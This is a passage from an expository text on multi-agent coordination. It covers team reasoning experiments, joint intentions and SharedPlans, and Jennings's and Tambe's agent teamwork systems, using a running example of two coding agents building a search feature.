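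Bardsley and Ule then tested team reasoning against best responses to a partner who chooses at random. In their game, two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount, and if they differ, each loses the larger of the two. A player using team reasoning would choose 10. Against a random partner, choosing 10 loses 8 on average, while the best choices, 2 and 3, lose only 5.2. Each person played both with a partner whose number was drawn at random by a computer and with a partner who chose freely. A second experiment used harder games, to make players doubt whether others would work out the best combination.

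In both experiments, the most common behaviour fitted team reasoning rather than best responses to a random partner. Some players' choices fitted neither account, and only a little behaviour in the harder games looked like a response to a random partner. These results count against best-response reasoning only when it starts from the belief that a partner chooses at random. A best-responding player who expected others to notice 10 because it pays the most would also have chosen 10.

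### Several equally good plans

Premise 4 requires a single best combination, and Gold and Sugden leave open what a team should do when there are several. Suppose k agents must all choose the same option, r options are equally good, and each agent picks one at random. The chance that they all match is 1 in r^(k−1), so three agents choosing among four equally good file formats would succeed about once in 16 attempts. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, proves a corresponding limit for a class of symmetric games: the best payoff can be up to r^(k−1) times what the agents get by choosing at random. He concludes that a satisfactory theory must allow agents to link their random choices, for example through a coin toss they can all see.

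A team may also do better by aiming for a slightly smaller reward. Bardsley and colleagues offered people four options, three worth 10 and one worth 9, with a reward only if both players picked the same one. The most common choice was the 9. If the players cannot tell the 10s apart, a plan to "pick a 10" succeeds a third of the time and is worth about 3.3 on average, whereas a plan to pick the 9 always succeeds and is worth 9. Team reasoning explains this choice if the players think of their options as "any 10" and "the 9". But the 9 is also the best response to a partner who chooses randomly between those two descriptions, so the result does not favour either theory.

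*Virtual bargaining* is a related account of how people coordinate without talking. Each person imagines what the group would agree to if its members could negotiate, and then acts on that agreement. In Hi-Lo, they would agree on High. When several agreements would be equally good, people must also work out which one their partner has in mind.

In *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans*, Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024) studied coordination in pairs of people who played 30 rounds without communicating. In each round, both players decided whether to press a button. In the second experiment, if only one player pressed, that player earned 7 points and the other earned 3. If neither pressed, each earned 1, and if both did, each lost 1. Both players therefore did better when only one of them pressed, but each preferred to be the one who did.

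Each player had a colour, red or blue, and before every round both saw the roll of a coloured die. They could tacitly agree that each would press when the die showed their own colour. Pressing when it showed the other player's colour would have worked just as well, and so would taking turns.

In the first experiment, which had similar payoffs and a die that could also land on yellow, players pressed about 72% of the time when the die showed their own colour, 58% when it showed yellow and 45% when it showed their partner's colour. The share of pairs in which exactly one player pressed rose from 47.5% in the first round to 67.8% in the last. It would be 50% if each player pressed at random half the time. In the second experiment, some players had a die that always landed on yellow, so it could not guide them. Six of these pairs took turns for most of the game, and in another five one player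 nearly always pressed while the other held back.

Le Pargneux and colleagues also built a model of a player who looks for a tacit agreement. It reproduced 67.0% of choices in the first experiment and 73.6% in the second. A simple learning model, which tracked past payoffs from pressing and not pressing, reproduced 61.5% and 59.7%, but it did not include the die. The agreement model counts how often the partner has pressed in rounds of each colour and becomes less likely to press on colours where the partner does. An agent using fictitious play with a separate count for each colour would behave similarly. The comparison therefore shows that people used the die, but not that they imagined a bargain.

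People may also weigh an imagined agreement against habit. In *The trade-off between rule-based thinking and mutual benefit in tacit coordination*, Le Pargneux, Levine and colleagues (2025) gave 252 people a repeated coordination game in which precedent conflicted with what would benefit both players most at the time. A model combining both considerations described the players' 22,680 choices better than the other models the researchers tried.

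Gold and Colman doubt that virtual bargaining can show why coordinating is rational. The players haven't actually bargained, and an agreement they would have made gives neither player a reason to expect the other to keep it. In the dice game, a partner's earlier choices can provide that reason, but a single round of Hi-Lo has no earlier choices.

### Is it only best response with confident beliefs?

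A sceptic might say that team reasoning adds nothing to best-response reasoning except confidence about what the other agent will do. If the premises hold, A can infer that B will play High, which makes High A's best response. The same is true in every common-payoff game, because the best combination of actions is always a Nash equilibrium.

Gold and Sugden reply that the two kinds of reasoning lead to different conclusions. With best-response reasoning, A can conclude only that it should play High if it expects B to do so, and rationality alone does not give A that expectation. With team reasoning, A concludes that it should play High without relying on that expectation, so it can reach that conclusion before working out what B will do.

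The reply succeeds, but only because A already knows a good deal about B. Common knowledge that B identifies with the team also gives A a confident belief, but about how B thinks rather than what B has done. The difference shows when the two kinds of evidence conflict. After a hundred tasks with lists, two agents that relied on past choices would use lists again, while two that still regarded each other as team members would both use dictionaries on the next task, without exchanging a message.

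Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, use this distinction to explain what makes an intention collective. The philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller had proposed, roughly, that two people intend something together when each intends to do their own part, believes the other will do theirs, and believes the other believes the same. But that also seems to describe two rivals for a piece of food, one of whom always demands all of it while the other always backs down to avoid a fight. Each predicts the other correctly and makes the best response, yet they are hardly acting together. According to Gold and Sugden, the definition leaves out the reasoning behind the intentions, which are collective when the members reached them by asking what the group should do.

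### What makes an agent identify with the team

Bacharach thought that identifying with a group was a psychological process, not a choice. He compared it to the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. A player may likewise see a game as a problem "for me" or "for us", and the second view comes more readily when some outcome is better for every player than one of the game's equilibria. Both Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma have this feature. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma a player may instead notice that the other could exploit her, and then she may not see the two of them as a team.

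The philosopher Susan Hurley wanted a theory of rational choice to tell people which group, if any, they should act as part of. Gold and Colman think this is probably impossible if rationality means only pursuing one's goals effectively. Comparing individual and team reasoning requires a goal to judge them by, and that goal must already belong to either the individual or the group. A moral theory could supply a goal, but the reason to join the team would then be moral.

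Agents with a common payoff avoid part of this difficulty, because each agent's goal is also the group's goal. But A still gains from reasoning as a team member only if B is likely enough to do the same, so the original coordination problem recurs in the choice of how to reason. The developer can help by telling both agents that they are a team, what the team's objective is, and that both have received this instruction. Whether the agents then reason as a team has to be tested.

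Sugden holds that people may choose to reason as a team, but that rationality does not require it. His version also requires assurance, meaning that a member acts on the team's plan only if it has reason to believe that the others accept the same way of reasoning and will act on it. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that binds each country when it ratifies, but gives it nothing to carry out until enough others have ratified too.

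In later work, Sugden also counts a convention as a solution if it gives every player more than they could guarantee alone, even when a better convention exists. Gold and Colman note that (Low, Low) then qualifies in Hi-Lo, so this version of the theory no longer singles out High. Two agents with a long history of exchanging lists could each regard continuing to use lists as their part in a team effort. A public commitment to dictionaries, the better option, would give them the same kind of assurance about using those instead.

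## Joint intentions and shared plans: commitments to teammates

Team reasoning picks the best combination of actions at a single moment. But the developer's two agents may work on the search feature for hours, during which either can hit an obstacle, find a better method or lose track of the other. A commitment to dictionaries helps only if it survives such changes and ends when it should. Philosophers have asked what keeps people acting together over time, and computer scientists have turned some of their answers into rules for programs.

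### What partners have to intend

The philosopher Michael Bratman treats an intention as a plan that guides later choices. Someone who intends to paint her house goes on to make smaller plans for buying paint and cleaning the walls. Two people who intend to paint it together each make such subplans, and the subplans have to fit. In Bratman's account, as Gold and Sugden present it, A and B share an intention to build the search feature when:

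1. each intends that they build it together;
2. each intends this partly because the other does;
3. their subplans *mesh*, meaning that there is some way of building the feature in which both subplans succeed;
4. all of this is common knowledge between them.

If A plans to return a list and B plans a page that takes a dictionary, their subplans do not mesh, even if both want the search to work.

Bratman also expects partners to respond to each other, the way two singers in a duet adjust to each other's timing. If the developer's instructions settled every detail and the agents never looked at each other's work, he would call the result "pre-packaged cooperation". Each partner must also be willing, in at least some circumstances, to help the other with an unexpected problem.

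Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, holds that people who set out to do something together enter a *joint commitment*, which none of them can cancel without the others' agreement. If two people are walking together and one turns off without a word, the other has standing to complain. Bratman can say that the walker who left was rude or broke a promise, but his definition of shared intention leaves each partner free to change their mind.

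According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, Gilbert also rejects as too weak the view that a group believes something whenever most members believe it and this is common knowledge among them. Blomberg, by contrast, argues that cooperation does not need intentions about one another's intentions. He argues that people can cooperate by acting as if to bring about the goal of a single, properly functioning body of which they would be parts.

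### Telling partners from rivals

Tuomela and Miller's definition, in which each person intends to do their own part and expects the other to do theirs, also fits the two rivals for food, one of whom always backs down. Gold and Sugden make the same objection with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two fishers who share a stock of fish. Each overfishes and correctly expects the other to do the same. The fishers meet the core of the definition, though neither intends that "we" should exhaust the stock. It seems that any Nash equilibrium would count as something the players intend together.

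Tuomela and Miller partly answer this by adding that each person acts so that the participants succeed in the whole action. That excludes the fishers, who would overfish anyway, but Gold and Sugden find it unclear how it excludes the rivals. John Searle answers that a "we-intention" is a basic state of mind that no combination of individual intentions and beliefs can replace. When Jones stirs a sauce while Smith pours, Jones intends that *we* make the sauce by means of his stirring. Gold and Sugden reply that the aggressive rival could equally intend that "we" reach the usual outcome by means of his demanding everything. Searle would deny that the rivals are cooperating, but he does not analyse cooperation.

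Bratman's core conditions arguably fit the rivals too, since each one's intention depends on the other's. His requirement that partners help each other rules them out. Gold and Sugden complain that he states this requirement only informally, but it suggests a test. A partner who discovers something that affects the joint effort tells the other, whereas if the timid rival learned that the aggressive one had an injured leg, he would take the food and say nothing.

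### Commitments that last until both sides know

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) builds a formal theory around that behaviour. Its example is a convoy of two cars, in which A leads and B follows until B knows the way home. Suppose each driver intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the intention to lead, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off.

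The convoy can also fail without any such discovery. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to pull over, even if A would have stopped.

The theory starts by defining a *persistent goal* for a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal p if it believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that its reason q for wanting p no longer holds. For the search feature, p might be "the site has a working search" and q might be "the developer still wants one".

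This cannot be extended to a pair simply by replacing belief with *mutual belief*, in which each agent believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. The extension fails when one agent learns something alone. If A discovers that p is impossible, it must stop wanting p, but the pair's shared goal was supposed to last until they *mutually* believed that p was impossible, and B does not believe it yet. Letting the goal lapse whenever mutual confidence disappears would be no better, because any doubt about the partner would then end the agreement.

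Levesque and colleagues therefore have each agent keep a *weak goal*, which takes one of three forms:

| What the agent believes about p | What the agent wants |
|---|---|
| Not yet true, but possible | To bring p about |
| Already true | Mutual belief that p is true |
| Impossible | Mutual belief that p is impossible |

Two agents have a *joint persistent goal* p, relative to a reason q, when they mutually believe that p is not yet true, mutually believe that both want it, and keep their weak goals, again by mutual belief, until

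MB(p) or MB(never p) or MB(not q),

where MB means that the two agents mutually believe what stands in brackets. In other words, they can drop the goal once they both know that they have achieved it, that they cannot achieve it, or that it has become irrelevant.

Each agent keeps p as an individual persistent goal as long as it thinks p is still open, so it may not quit merely because it suspects that its partner has quit. An agent that privately learns that p is true or impossible stops working on p but acquires a new persistent goal of making that fact mutually believed, which is known as the duty to inform. The 1990 definition has no matching provision for an agent that privately learns that q has failed, so that agent would have to keep p as a goal until its partner also knew. Later versions of the theory treat learning that p is irrelevant the same way as learning that p is true or impossible.

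The result lies between Bratman's account and Gilbert's. Strictly speaking, one agent's discovery ends the joint commitment, because that agent no longer wants p, but it cannot abandon its partner until both know why it no longer wants p.

Team members have a *joint intention* when they have a joint persistent goal to have done an action together, while mutually believing throughout that they are doing it. Levesque and colleagues use this to explain why people say "ready" before lifting something heavy and "uh-huh" while someone gives them directions. A joint intention to move a piano does not commit either mover to lifting his end alone, which would achieve nothing. A mover who finds that his partner can't lift may refuse to try.

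### When search turns out to be impossible

Suppose that an hour into the work, A finds that the shop stores its customers' names encrypted and that only an outside payment company holds the key. This means nobody can write a function that looks customers up by name.

If the agents have only individual intentions, A drops its task and does nothing further. B keeps building the page, tests it against made-up data, and finishes three hours later. The developer gets a polished page that calls a function nobody will write.

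With a joint persistent goal, A stops writing the function but is still committed to telling B about the encryption. B confirms, and both stop. The message also lets B object, perhaps because B has seen a readable copy of the names elsewhere in the site. Levesque and colleagues leave out such corrections by assuming that an agent never changes its mind once it thinks a goal is impossible.

The duty also helps when nothing has gone wrong, because it gives B a way to interpret silence. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A has given up by noon, and that nine messages in ten arrive. If A has no duty to report, hearing nothing leaves B at 20%. If A would certainly have reported, silence after giving up requires a lost message, and the probability falls to

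(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2%.

B can carry on with some confidence instead of checking A's branch every few minutes.

An agent that chose by best response might send the same message. The developer loses if B wastes three hours, so an agent with her payoff gains by sending the message whenever the waste would be a bigger loss than sending it. But A would have to work out what B would do without the message, and B could trust A's silence only if it expected A to make that calculation correctly. With a standing duty, neither agent has to rely on that calculation, though some messages will turn out to be unnecessary.

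### SharedPlans

A joint persistent goal determines when a team may stop, but specifies little about how the team divides the work. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner had proposed a theory of shared plans to address this, but Levesque and colleagues criticised it for the same weakness as the drivers' first arrangement. Grosz and Sarit Kraus then revised the theory, adding commitments to the joint activity and allowing for agents that only partly know how to carry it out. They published the full version, *SharedPlans*, in 1996.

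A group with a complete shared plan has a recipe, a set of steps that together accomplish the task. The members mutually believe in the recipe, and each step has an agent or smaller group that intends to do it and can. Few teams have all this when they start. A *partial* shared plan lets them begin with some steps undecided, as long as they are committed to the task and to working out the rest. A and B could agree that one writes the lookup function and the other the page, and leave the error messages until they know which errors occur.

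Grosz and Kraus distinguish two kinds of intention. An agent *intends to* perform its own step, which commits it to finding a way to perform the step and then doing so. It also *intends that* its teammates succeed in their steps. An agent cannot perform a teammate's step by intending that the teammate succeed, but this intention still constrains and guides what the agent does.

Intending that a teammate's work succeed prevents clashes, because an agent should not adopt an intention that conflicts with those it already has. Suppose A wants to rename a file that B's page loads. If A intended only to finish the lookup function, renaming the file would not conflict with that intention. Since A also intends that B's page work, A has to leave the name alone or agree on the change with B first.

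The theory accounts for help in much the same way. If A finishes early and sees that B has no realistic records to test the page with, supplying some would promote an outcome that A already intends. A still has to weigh the effort against its other commitments, so it is not obliged to do everything that might be useful. Levesque and colleagues derive a similar result from the partners' joint commitment to the whole action. Such partners will not knowingly make each other's part impossible, and one who has finished may redo his part if the other runs into difficulty.

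Grosz and Kraus also cover *contracting out*, where an agent gets an outsider to do a step. If B hires a third agent to translate the page's labels into French, B intends that the translation succeed. The translator needs no commitment to the search feature and may not know it exists. It would therefore have no reason of its own to point out a label that looked wrong for a search page, though a teammate would.

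### Jennings's power-network experiments

Nicholas Jennings saw the failures these theories describe in software he had built. In *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments*, Jennings (1992) reports that his programs for managing an electricity network kept working on goals that one of them had already detected were obsolete, dropped requests without telling the requester, and waited for the results of abandoned tasks. He responded with a model called *joint responsibility*, which commits agents to an agreed plan as well as to a goal. An agent that finds the plan unworkable stops following it and tells the others, and the group looks for another plan if the goal is still worth pursuing.

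Jennings tested the model in a simulation based on a real application in northern Spain. Three agents diagnosed faults in the network. One monitored its condition, one located the fault, and one worked out which area had lost power. He built three versions of the team:

| Community | Joint plan | What agents tell one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsible** | Yes | That the goal or plan has failed, and why |
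| **Implicit** | No, only individual intentions | Results they think others can use |
| **Selfish** | Yes | Nothing about a failure they discover |

A complete diagnosis took 68 time steps, and a message took one. Jennings measured *wasted effort*, the number of steps an agent spent on the job after it had become pointless.

In one test the fault was a false alarm, which the monitoring agent could discover only after a check that took seven steps. In the responsible team, the other two agents stopped one step after the monitoring agent did, when its message arrived. The implicit team did equally well because its monitoring agent routinely reported changes in the network. In the selfish team, the monitoring agent stopped and left the other two to finish their work, so an early false alarm wasted far more effort than a late one.

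The implicit team did worse when the agent locating the fault found that too much data was missing. It stopped without telling the monitoring agent, because these agents sent each other only results and it had none. The monitoring agent kept waiting for a diagnosis and would have looped forever if Jennings had not set a limit of 80 steps. Two coding agents that communicate only through finished code would have the same problem, since an agent that has given up has no code to send.

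Jennings then varied the probability that something would go wrong, averaging 100 runs at each setting. The responsible team wasted the least and the selfish team the most, and the responsible team's waste rose least steeply as trouble became more likely. The implicit team, whose agents had no joint plan but passed on useful results, did better than the selfish team, whose agents had agreed on a plan but did not tell each other when it failed. This comparison does not cleanly test planning against informing, because Jennings had also removed the routine exchange of results from the selfish team and had settled much of the implicit team's coordination in advance, when he designed it.

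Telling teammates about delays also helped. Jennings interrupted the agents with short extra tasks, so some fell behind schedule. Responsible agents announced the delay, and their teammates filled the gap with other work where they could. Members of the implicit team waited idly for results they did not know were late.

The responsible agents also compared each new promise with their earlier ones. In one example, the agent that maps the blackout has to do so from step 20 to step 35, when it had planned to check the conditions for restoring power. The map has a slightly higher priority, so the agent moves the check to step 36 and a still less important update of the network model to step 47.

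Setting this up took time. When a message took one step, the responsible team started work at step 19. The implicit team's monitoring agent started at step 7, and the others joined when its message arrived. When a message took 15 steps, the responsible team did not start until step 131, almost twice as long as the diagnosis took. On average, each extra step of message delay postponed the start by eight steps. The measure of wasted effort leaves out this waiting and the overhead of sending messages. Jennings's software partly allows for the setup time, since an agent that needs help with only a few steps can request it without forming a joint plan.

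In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) re-examined Jennings's approach using their own mathematical model. They confirmed its benefits in many versions of their example task but found other versions in which rival methods might do better.

### Messages that may not arrive

The duty to inform ends only with mutual belief, which Levesque and colleagues assume agents can always reach. Strictly speaking, agents cannot reach it over an unreliable channel. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) explain why, using the example of two hikers climbing a mountain by separate routes. The hikers have divided their camping equipment between them, so they must spend the night in the same place, either at the top or in a hut at the base. A storm is coming, and one texts the other to meet at the hut. The phone signal is poor,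 so he cannot be sure that she got the message. If she confirms, she cannot be sure that he got the confirmation.

No number of messages solves this. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest. Whoever sends the last message does not know whether it arrived. If it didn't, the hikers are one message short, which by assumption is not enough, so the sender cannot safely go to the hut.

Applied literally, the duty would require A to keep sending confirmations about the encrypted names forever. In practice A can stop much sooner, because B will end its useless work as soon as one message arrives, and neither agent loses anything if A remains unsure that B has heard.

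Switching to a new plan together is harder. Recall the climbing game, in which two patches are worth 7, two rewrites 11, and a rewrite combined with a patch −30. Suppose both agents are about to patch, A would like them both to rewrite, and one message in ten never arrives. If A sends the proposal and begins rewriting, the expected payoff is

0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 30 = 6.9,

slightly less than the 7 they would get by leaving things alone. Suppose instead that A waits for B's confirmation. Now B is the one who may end up rewriting alone, and the expected payoff is 6.91. If B also waits for A to confirm the confirmation, it is about 6.92. The payoff never reaches 7 however many rounds they add, because whoever sends the last message takes the same gamble.

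Sending the original proposal twice works far better. If the losses are independent, both copies are lost only 1% of the time, and the expected payoff rises to about 10.6. Agents deciding whether to switch can gain more from a more reliable message than from further reasoning about each other's beliefs.

People tend to overlook the problem. Bolander and colleagues had 802 participants play a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart, each knowing only their own arrival time. They want to meet in the canteen, but only if both arrive before 9:00. Otherwise both should go to their offices. Someone who arrives at 8:50 should choose the office, since the colleague may come at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 must then consider that the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and choose the office, and the same reasoning extends back to the earliest arrival. Participants still tried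 to meet when they had only a few levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge, although a mismatch could cost them hundreds of times more than a successful meeting.

Partners can sometimes gain common knowledge without exchanging messages, by seeing the same thing at the same time or hearing a public announcement. Levesque and colleagues also mention that the reason q can include an expiry date. If A and B have agreed to abandon the feature unless it is finished by Friday, and each has a reliable clock, they can both stop on Friday without sending a message.

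### The price of staying committed

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, describe agents in joint activity as accepting some overhead in order to share the work in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings. The formal theory has no criterion for when the overhead is too high. Pynadath and Tambe point out that it prescribes mutual belief without accounting for the overhead of attaining it, so agents that follow it blindly could coordinate very badly. In their view, mutual belief is valuable only insofar as it improves the team's results. Tambe's own system, STEAM, accordingly weighs a message's benefit against the overhead of sending it.

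Commitment can also keep a team working too long. Suppose the encrypted names can be recovered, but this would take two weeks and the developer wanted the feature by the evening. The goal is neither achieved nor impossible, and she may still want it in principle. Levesque and colleagues call an agent with a persistent goal "fanatically" committed, and note that it would be better to let agents drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one. The developer could avoid the problem in this case by building a limit into the reason for the task, such as "she wants search if it takes less than a day". She would have to think of the limit beforehand, and both agents would have to recognise when they had passed it.

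By the same rules, an agent must carry on even if it believes its partner is about to tell it to stop. Levesque and colleagues give two reasons for this. The agent knows its partner will eventually tell it if the work is futile, and if partners quit at the first suspicion, their joint projects would collapse over misunderstandings. The strength of the first reason depends on how quickly messages arrive. In Jennings's experiments, the effort wasted by agents that relied on a teammate's warning grew in line with the time a message took.

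Both defences also assume that the partner really has the commitment. If B suspects that A does not share the goal, the two have no joint commitment by definition, even if A believes that they do. The same is true if A merely believes that B is suspicious. The definitions specify what B would need to believe about A, but Levesque and colleagues offer no method for recognising a true commitment or avoiding deception, so B has to look for evidence in what A says and does. Experiments are needed to find out whether language-model agents keep their promises to one another.

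## Learning what a teammate intends: messages and observation

A plan that assigns the lookup function to agent A and the page to agent B is of little use if A doesn't know whether B is still working on the page. B can send a message, or A can infer it from B's actions. Messages take time to write and read, and they may only repeat what the teammate already knows. Observation avoids that overhead, but an action such as opening a file can fit several intentions.

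### Joint intentions in a team of simulated pilots

In the mid-1990s, Milind Tambe was programming simulated helicopter pilots for military training, using coordination rules written for particular situations. His paper *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) lists ways the pilots' teamwork failed. A commander broke off a battle and flew home alone, leaving its company behind. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the other pilots waited indefinitely for its report. One pilot processed its orders before the others and set off without them. The programmers could fix each failure by adding a rule, but only after it had happened, and the new rule rarely helped in other situations.

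Tambe's replacement was STEAM, a general model of teamwork that builds on joint intentions. Before a step that involves the whole team, the leader broadcasts a request and repeats it if the others don't answer in time. The others confirm one after another, and the step begins when everyone has confirmed. Each pilot has the duty to inform from the moment it asks or confirms. A step can contain smaller steps for a subteam or a single pilot, so the team builds a hierarchy of intentions that resembles a partial shared plan. STEAM has no procedure for negotiating disagreements, and the leader's choice prevails.

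When an agent tells its teammates to end one step, it also gives them the information they need for the next. For example, a pilot that sees enemy tanks on the route tells the others to abandon the route and gives the tanks' position so they can plan a detour.

The designer also specifies how a step depends on its parts. Some steps need every part to succeed, some need only one, and sometimes one agent can't do its part unless another does its own. The search feature needs both the lookup function and the page. If B drops out, A can infer that the feature is in danger, and under STEAM repairing the team becomes a joint task. The agents look for a member with the right abilities, exclude anyone whose current part is just as essential, and announce the replacement. A could not take over the page under that rule, because the feature also needs the function. The pair would have to declare the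 feature a failure, even though A could have written the page after finishing the function.

### When a message is worth sending

STEAM departs from a literal duty to inform by letting agents stay silent. Let τ be the probability that a teammate does not already know the news, C_mt the cost of the resulting miscoordination, and C_c the cost of a message. Speaking costs C_c for certain, and silence costs τ × C_mt on average, so an agent speaks when

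τ × C_mt > C_c.

Suppose A discovers that the customers' names are encrypted. If B doesn't know this, it will waste three hours on the page. A message takes five minutes of the agents' time, so A should send one if the chance that B doesn't know is above 5/180, or about 3%. If B would waste only two minutes, A should not send the message even if it is certain that B doesn't know.

STEAM uses the same kind of test to decide whether the team needs to exchange requests and confirmations before a step, or whether everyone is probably committed to it already. It also allows for doubt about the information an agent reports. For example, a pilot that is unsure whether a distant tank blocks the route can report a threat without telling the team to abandon the route.

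STEAM bases these decisions on crude estimates. It rates the quantities only as low, medium or high, and assumes that teammates in the same place can see the same things. These estimates are still enough to produce sensible changes in behaviour. In good visibility, the pilots don't announce each waypoint they pass, because the others can probably see it and little depends on it. They do report tanks, even though the others can probably see them too, because the consequences of wrongly assuming so are serious. In poor visibility, they announce waypoints too.

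Tambe compared this "balanced" team with a "cautious" one that always sent messages and a "reckless" one that sent them only when silence could do serious harm. The cautious team completed its missions but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced team, and its simulation could not run in real time with more than six pilots on an attack mission. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle, but it completed a transport mission with one or two messages. The balanced team sent far more on that mission than it needed to. When Tambe made the transport helicopters arrive late at their meeting point, the reckless team failed and the balanced team carried on.

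All 283 of STEAM's general rules transferred unchanged from the attack missions to the transport missions. In simulated soccer, Tambe could use only 110 of them. One reason was that monitoring a teammate's role requires some way to see how the teammate is doing, and the players often couldn't tell when a teammate had failed at something, such as a pass.

### Putting commitments and payoffs in one model

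Tambe's comparison shows that selective messages can beat constant talk or near silence, but not how close STEAM comes to the best possible rule. To measure that, Pynadath and Tambe developed the *communicative multiagent team decision problem*, or COM-MTDP. It extends Marschak and Radner's team theory to tasks that unfold over time, and has eight parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the search example |
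|---|---|---|
| **S** | Possible states of the world | How far each half has progressed |
| **A** | Each agent's actions | Edit, test or wait |
| **Σ** | Each agent's messages | "The names are encrypted" |
| **P** | How likely each state is to follow, given the current state and the actions | An edit may fix a fault or introduce one |
| **Ω** | What each agent may observe | Files, test results |
| **O** | How likely each observation is | A test may miss a fault |
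| **B** | Each agent's possible beliefs | What it has seen and heard so far |
| **R** | The team's common reward | Value of a working search, less the cost of messages |

At each step, every agent makes an observation, updates its beliefs, and may send a message. It updates its beliefs again after hearing from the others, then acts. Messages earn no reward and may carry a penalty, so they help only if they lead to better actions later. A strategy gives each agent one rule for sending messages and another for acting, and its value is the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, T.

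A joint-intention rule such as "announce the goal as soon as you know the team has reached it" is then scored like any other communication rule. Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and intact, and that every agent knows the model and knows that the others know it. Their scores therefore don't account for the problems that unreliable channels cause.

### How hard it is to find the best strategy

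The difficulty of finding the best strategy depends on what the agents can see and what messages cost:

| What the agents observe | No messages | Costly messages | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each agent sees the whole state** | P | P | P |
| **Their pooled observations reveal the state** | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| **Pooled observations leave some doubt** | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| **Nobody observes anything** | NP | NP | NP |

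The entries are *complexity classes*, and each problem is among the hardest in its class. A computer can solve a problem in P in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. It can check a proposed solution to a problem in NP that quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. Problems in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take to solve. The hardest problems in NEXP provably can't be solved in polynomial time.

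The number of possible rules for acting grows quickly. Suppose an agent makes one of two observations at each of five steps and chooses between two actions each time. It can have 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 histories of observations. A rule picks one of the two actions for each history, so there are 2⁶² possible rules, more than four billion billion. The value of each rule depends on the teammate's rule, and the teammate acts on observations that the agent may never see.

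Much of this difficulty goes away when sending messages carries no penalty, because the agents can share everything they observe and the planner can treat them as one agent. Pynadath and Tambe prove that no communication rule does better than complete sharing in this case. A team that shares everything can still act as it would have with less information.

Messages make no difference if every agent sees the whole state or if no agent sees anything, because the agents then have nothing new to tell one another. The search feature falls between these extremes, since A sees the customer data and B sees how the page behaves. Even where the table lists P, there may be too many states for an exact solution. Many practical systems avoid the full problem by having human experts supply the plan, so the agents only have to decide when to send messages.

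### An escort, a transport and a radar

Pynadath and Tambe took this route and studied a single decision. An agent has just learned that the team has reached a goal, and it must decide whether to announce this. The agent should send the message when

(expected reward from later actions if it speaks) − (expected reward from later actions if it stays silent) ≥ expected cost of the message.

This resembles STEAM's inequality, but the agent considers every history that fits what it has seen and every way events could continue, instead of using one fixed probability and one fixed cost. The computation grows as (number of states × number of combined observations)ᵀ. Pynadath and Tambe call the resulting policy *locally optimal* because the agent considers only whether to speak at the moment it learns the news.

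In their test, two helicopters, an escort and a transport, cross enemy territory. An enemy radar stands at an unknown point on the route. The escort can destroy it, but the transport has to fly low to avoid detection, at half its normal speed. The transport can speed up once it knows the radar is gone, either because it saw the destruction or because the escort told it. The team earns a reward for every step each helicopter spends at the destination.

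Pynadath and Tambe varied two quantities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1: the cost of a message, and how easily the transport could see the destruction. For each combination they calculated how much reward a rule lost compared with the locally optimal policy:

| Rule for the escort | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Always announce (Jennings's rule)** | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| **Never announce** | 0.160 | 0.700 |
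| **STEAM, low cost of miscoordination** | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| **STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination** | 0.083 | 0.587 |

When messages carry no penalty, always announcing matches the locally optimal policy exactly. It remains a good rule when the penalty is small and the transport is unlikely to see the destruction, which are the conditions where silence does worst. Always announcing does worst when the penalty is large and the transport can see the destruction itself, because the escort then incurs the penalty to report what its partner already knows.

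Always announcing did no better than never announcing when averaged over all the combinations. But that average gives equal weight to messages with a penalty of 1 and messages with no penalty, and real teams may face mostly one kind. The search example, where a five-minute message could save three hours, is closer to the conditions that favour announcing.

STEAM loses reward because it must make the same choice about sending a message whenever the cost and visibility are the same. Suppose each step at the destination is worth 0.1, a message costs 0.5, and there is a 70% chance that the transport did not see the destruction. If the transport has nine units of distance left, flying low would take it 18 steps instead of 9, so the message is worth 0.7 × 9 × 0.1 = 0.63, more than it costs, and the escort should send it. With six units left, the message is worth only 0.42 and the escort should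 not send it, so always sending or never sending would be wrong in one of these cases.

In many of the combinations, the locally optimal escort sometimes sent no message even though the transport might not have known about the radar, because mutual belief was not worth the penalty for sending one. Pynadath and Tambe also found that STEAM tended to send too many messages when the transport could see little and the penalty for messages was high. Tambe had noticed this in a more realistic simulation but had treated it as an isolated case.

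A search through all possible strategies found a policy slightly better than the locally optimal one. If the transport had a good chance of seeing the destruction, the escort waited one step and checked how far the transport had moved. If the transport had sped up, it knew the radar was destroyed, and the escort avoided the penalty for sending a message. Otherwise, the escort sent one. Nobody had programmed the escort to infer what the transport knew from how it flew. The new policy added only 0.011 to the reward on average and 0.120 at most, and the search took more than 150 minutes, compared with less than five seconds for the locally optimal policy.

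### Working backwards from actions to goals

Planning starts with a goal and finds an action that serves it. *Inverse planning* starts with the action and infers the goal. An observer begins with a probability for each goal and updates it by Bayes' rule:

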